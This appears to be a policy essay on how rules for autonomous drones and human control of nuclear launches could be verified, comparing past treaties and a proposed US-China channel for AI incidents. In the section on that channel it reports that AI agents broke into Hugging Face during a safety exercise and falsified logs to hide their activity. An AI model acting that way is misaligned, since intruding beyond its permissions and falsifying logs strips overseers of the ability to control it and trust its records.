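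Robin Geiss of UNIDIR wants voluntary guidelines for industry. These could cover design and traceability, which governments removed from the CCW text in September. Such matters include whether a drone's software is predictable, whether it records why it chose a target and whether it has a search mode, and they depend largely on the manufacturer. A company could follow the guidelines even if its government had voted against a treaty.

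Companies would follow the guidelines more readily if their customers asked them to. Recording each targeting decision makes a drone slightly more expensive and leaves a record that investigators could recover from the wreckage, and an army may not want either. Governments could solve this by writing the guidelines into their purchase contracts. Turkey has stated for the record that nothing in the CCW text should require anyone to share source code or training data. If companies take the same view of the guidelines, buyers will have to test the weapons themselves to verify the companies' promises.

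## Verification studies and the record of past arms control

A government can rarely take apart and test a rival army's drone, and might learn little if it did. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) points out that the same drone can attack on an operator's command or by itself, and that only the control software differs. Even if inspectors read all of that software and found nothing wrong, the army could load another version an hour later. Altmann therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an unmanned weapon cannot attack autonomously.

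Nuclear inspectors could usually measure something physical. The Soviet Union had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network are not yet good enough to convince all experts.

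A nuclear command system (NC3) is even harder to check, since no state opens its own to foreign inspectors, who might learn how to disable it. States also define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term mainly for the software of command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. Two honest declarations could therefore describe different things. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce a human role.

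Some researchers are more hopeful about verifying AI in general. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical inspections of data centers can often replace technical checks that do not work yet. But their optimism is based largely on the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings visible to satellites, while a drone's recognition software runs on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

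### Ways to check

The least intrusive method is for states to declare which weapons they have. European states already exchange photographs and basic data on their tanks and other major weapons, and Altmann suggests doing the same for remotely controlled weapons. Foreign officers could also watch exercises. A government could demonstrate that its drone does not fire until an operator sends a command, although this would show only how the drone behaved in one mode on the day of the demonstration.

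Declarations may be better at exposing a large secret program than at exposing a hidden setting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argue that effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing with the computer in charge, which would be hard to hide. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument, because an army can now test the software for such weapons during real attacks, where a trial looks like any other drone flight.

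Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check afterward whether a person ordered an attack. It would work in four steps:

1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station saves the video the operator saw, the commands, a film of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A hash function turns this record into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different string, and nobody can work out the record from the string.
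3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the string with the time. It sends the string to a second box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fired.
4. An international organization collects the strings. Months later, it asks for the full records of some attacks and hashes them again. If the strings match, nobody has altered the records since. The times show whether the order came before the shot.

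The state would reveal very little during the war, because the strings are meaningless by themselves. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

A matching string proves only that a record has not changed, and the record may have been false from the start. For example, a program could send the order, and AI could generate the film of the operator's hands. Even a genuine record does not prove that the operator made a real decision, although it would show if the approval took only one second. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

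Random checks would catch careless cheating. Suppose an army reports 10,000 attacks, and 50 have no valid record. If the organization asks for 100 records at random, it has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 50. With 500 records, the chance rises to about 92%. An army could avoid detection by leaving its autonomous attacks out of the count, so the organization would also need reports from the places that were hit.

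Drones that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure. Altmann's version has them send their data to the control station just before the strike. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link before then. In that case, a record of the pilot choosing a target would survive, but not of what the software finally hit. A drone with no radio or cable could carry only an approval given before launch. If such a drone hit a moving truck that nobody could have picked in advance, investigators would have good evidence of a breach.

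Inspectors could also check part of the software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggests dividing a drone's systems into those inspectors may examine and those that stay secret. To check that a person orders every shot, inspectors would read only the code that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If a command can come from a secret part, they have to assume that AI can fire. A short program called a checkpoint could block such commands, and inspectors could understand it much more easily than the whole system.

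They would then keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the drone's code on the next visit. An army could run other software between visits and restore the approved code before the next one. Mittelsteadt proposes a device on the drone that regularly hashes the code and broadcasts the result, but the army might give that device a copy of the approved code while the drone ran something else. Another proposal is to monitor the faint radiation a processor emits as it runs code, which could reveal a change, though Mittelsteadt says this needs more research.

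Legitimate updates are a problem too, because they change the hash just as forbidden ones would. If a country had 50 types of drone and updated each one weekly, inspectors would have 2,600 new versions to examine every year.

A ban on targeting people is harder to check this way, because the code that releases the weapon may be identical whether the target is a truck or a soldier. Inspectors would have to test the recognition software, which armies guard closely. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, might help. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system of digital "passports" for warheads in which a state could use such proofs to show that it was obeying a treaty's limits without revealing sensitive details.

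A state might prove that its recognition software ignores people in a set of test images. But the proof would not show that the drones at the front run that software, just as a proof about declared warheads cannot reveal an undeclared one.

If software is too secret to inspect, inspectors can look at hardware. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the absence of a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious about small drones, which may be able to act autonomously with an ordinary processor. The presence of a specialized chip is even weaker evidence of what a drone can do, because drones whose pilots choose the target use the same chips to steer the last few hundred meters.

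A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries own armed unmanned aircraft.

Both sides also have to trust the inspection equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors checked that their neutron detectors reacted to a test source but did little or nothing to check the detectors' software for tampering. Glass boxes would raise the same two concerns as other inspection equipment, that the device could be spying on the host and that the host could have tampered with it.

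Investigation after an attack needs the least cooperation. Kallenborn would look for reactions faster than any human's, swarms too large for the available operators to control, and wreckage with no means of receiving commands. Intercepted orders could add to the evidence. None of these signs is conclusive. A large swarm, for example, may be following routes that people programmed. Military drones may also destroy themselves or encrypt their data, though the one in Zaporizhzhia did neither.

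### Two rules as an outsider would see them

| Evidence | "A person authorizes every nuclear launch" | "No autonomous weapon targets people" |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Silos, bases and exercises, but not who or what gives the order | Factories, bases and large tests, but not what the software recognizes |
| Public documents | Doctrine, laws and pledges | Directives, contracts and sales brochures |
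| Intelligence and defectors | Possibly plans or orders for an automatic mode | Possibly target lists, manuals or orders |
| Inspections, if states allowed them | The officers, keys and codes needed for a launch | Radios, chips, weapon-release code and perhaps recognition software |
| Records of approval | Records from exercises | Records from real attacks |
| Evidence after a breach | A missile ordered by a machine looks like any other | Wreckage, video, witnesses and the pattern of casualties |
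| Easiest way to cheat | Keep an automatic mode beside the normal procedure | Load different recognition software after an inspection |

An investigation could help enforce the rule on drones, because an army that breaks it will probably do so many times. It would be almost useless for enforcing the nuclear rule, because the first breach might start a nuclear war. Evidence would have to come before then, most likely from people who know the system, as it did with the Soviet Perimeter.

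### What made past agreements last

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it has no inspections. China and the United States had both worked on such weapons, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale, but no army is known to have used them widely since. Gubrud and Altmann list this ban, along with the ban on bullets that expand in the body, among several that states regularly respect without any compliance measures.

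Armies gave up little under the protocol banning blinding laser weapons. They already had many ways to put enemy soldiers out of action, and the protocol let them keep laser rangefinders and lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A victim's eye injury could also expose a violation. It is unclear how much the protocol itself did to prevent the use of blinding lasers, because a weapon that few commanders want may disappear without a ban.

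The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines requires members to destroy the mines they already own. Members report on their stocks and can send fact-finding missions to each other. Gubrud and Altmann think the campaign groups behind the *Landmine and Cluster Munitions Monitor*, a yearly report, have in practice been the treaty's independent verifiers. Mines leave evidence in the ground and in the injuries that hospitals treat. In 2013 Yemen admitted that its forces had broken the treaty in 2011.

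Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they had decided that they might need mines against an invasion. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations during the war, although the treaty does not provide for this and does not let a member leave in the middle of a conflict. None of these decisions had anything to do with hidden mines, so better inspections would not have prevented them.

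The value of a weapon can matter more than the chance of detection. Suppose a government gains 10 units from secretly breaking a rule and loses 50 if it is caught. On average, it gains from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If the threat of invasion raises the weapon's value to 100, the government gains from cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

Inspections mattered most in the US-Russian nuclear treaties, which limited weapons that both sides considered vital. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed it 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the covered objects on its front end, so they could check the declared number of warheads without seeing how the warheads worked.

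Inspections had let two hostile governments trust each other's numbers for years, but they stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but without inspections Washington could no longer confirm this. Inspections could not create the political will to continue the treaty, which expired in February 2026.

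Inspectors can also miss facilities that a state does not declare. According to Baker, international nuclear inspections repeatedly failed to detect them, especially before the 1990s. In every case, the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Building a bomb takes years and large facilities, which gives others time to notice, whereas changing a drone's software can take minutes.

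The closest precedent for software may be biological weapons, because the same equipment can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons program. The 1972 convention banned these weapons without formal inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union developed them secretly until defectors exposed the program. The blinding laser ban had no inspections either, so their absence alone cannot explain the difference in compliance. Soviet leaders apparently thought biological weapons were worth the risk, and the weapons were easy to hide in laboratories.

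Uppsala University (2026) draws the same parallel with autonomous weapons. It also notes that some of the powers now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons blocked inspections for the biological weapons convention in 2001. It argues that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable, and that those conditions have not existed since the years after the Cold War. A separate Uppsala University analysis scores treaties by how intensively they verify compliance. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but states do not always agree to intensive verification of dangerous weapons. The biological weapons convention scores only 18.8, close to the Antarctic Treaty's 17.4.

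Hotlines and launch notifications have outlasted many of the limits on weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and War on the Rocks reports that they have used it dozens of times. Since a 1988 agreement, they have also notified each other at least a day before test launches of long-range missiles. Neither side gives up a weapon, and each benefits if the other does not mistake its test for an attack. A false notice is risky for the sender because the other side's radars will track the missile's path.

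These arrangements still depend on people to pass on notices and answer calls. In 1995, a notice about a Norwegian rocket was probably not passed on. China and the United States have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defense line since 2008, and Crisis Group thinks such mechanisms have contributed to stability between them. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

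Compliance in these cases was more common when the restricted weapon or activity had little military value, the terms were clearly defined, breaches were visible and both sides benefited. There are too few cases to separate the effects of these conditions, and governments mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep. Still, the cases suggest that the two rules in the table would face different problems.

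The ban on drones that target people looks more like the landmine treaty. Breaches would leave evidence, but armies facing large numbers of infantry would find the weapon useful, and the countries most worried about an invasion would have the strongest reason to withdraw. These drones are also harder to define than mines, because software trained to recognize vehicles can be retrained to recognize people.

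The rule on nuclear launches has more in common with the laser ban. As far as outsiders know, no nuclear-armed state wants a machine to decide on a launch, and each would be safer if the others kept people in charge. But a breach could go undetected until it was too late. The comparison fails for a broader rule covering early-warning software, because several states want AI in that software.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

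On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that five days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

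VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that the announcement left out what counts as an incident, how the channel would work and which agencies would use it. These questions were still open just before the Shenzhen summit in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the channel.

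The channel would be most useful when an AI system does something its owners did not intend and that the other country might mistake for an attack. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents like these entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had sent them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

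A message alone might not reassure Chinese officials, because an attacker could send it too. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If the United States would report 90% of its accidents but would also disguise 60% of its attacks as accidents, a message would lower their estimate only to about 14%. If the United States also had to hand over detailed logs and stop the agents while Chinese officials watched, it might do so in only 10% of attacks, and their estimate would fall to about 3%.

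Those logs may be wrong even if the government is honest, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Governments may also learn of an incident late. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. This process could take hours, but a nuclear alert allows only minutes, so the military operators of nuclear systems would need their own direct line.

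*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel that the two countries use regularly. It would leave clearly hostile incidents to other channels, which is sensible once the facts are known, but in the first hour neither government may know whether an incident was hostile. Regular use seems the more important recommendation, because officials who talk every month are more likely to answer in a crisis. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that past US-China dialogues lasted when they met regularly, kept to a narrow subject and were useful to both sides.

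The proposal would not verify any limit on weapons, including the oral understanding on human involvement that Bessent described in November. It is closer to the launch notifications and has a similar advantage, since neither side has to give up a capability to take part. But there is not yet a way to confirm an AI incident report as radars can confirm a launch notice.

### Whether an unverifiable rule is worth having

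Altmann quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government until 2021, as calling arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Many opponents of a treaty consider this reason enough to reject one, because cheats would gain an advantage. Altmann, who supports a ban, accepts this reasoning. Even honest governments might secretly keep banned weapons if they feared that others were doing so.

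Opponents of an agreement can also use verification as an excuse to reject it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a scientific finding. The two countries eventually agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where opponents can point to every imaginable way of cheating and governments will resist closer monitoring because it also helps spies.

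Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, had a more practical standard. Verification was adequate if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Autonomous drones might fail even this test. If an army turned on a hidden search mode in 100,000 drones overnight, its enemy would probably notice within days, but could respond in kind only if it had similar software ready. Careful governments would therefore keep such software in reserve, so the ban would do more to limit its use than to prevent governments from having it.

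A ban on autonomous weapons could save lives even without inspections, because soldiers who have to hide an autonomous mode cannot train with it openly or use it every day without leaving evidence. Gubrud and Altmann would also make violations a crime under national law and oblige soldiers and citizens to report them. Mittelsteadt adds that even imperfect checks can deter a government that is unsure whether it would get caught. These effects are weakest where soldiers and engineers cannot speak freely, so a ban without inspections would probably bind democracies more than their rivals.

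The objection carries less weight against the rule on nuclear launches, because keeping a person in charge protects a state from a war its own software might start, whatever its rivals do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recognizes that international limits on AI would be hard to verify and recommends self-imposed ones. A rival that secretly broke the rule would also gain no leverage, because nobody would know about the threat. It might still build a system like Perimeter to ensure retaliation, but that would rarely be a good reason for other states to build one.

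Governments could start keeping secure records of drone attacks before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes of the recordings and confirm on request that a recording is genuine. An army wrongly accused of letting a machine choose targets could use the records to defend itself, which gives it a reason to keep them even if its enemy does not.
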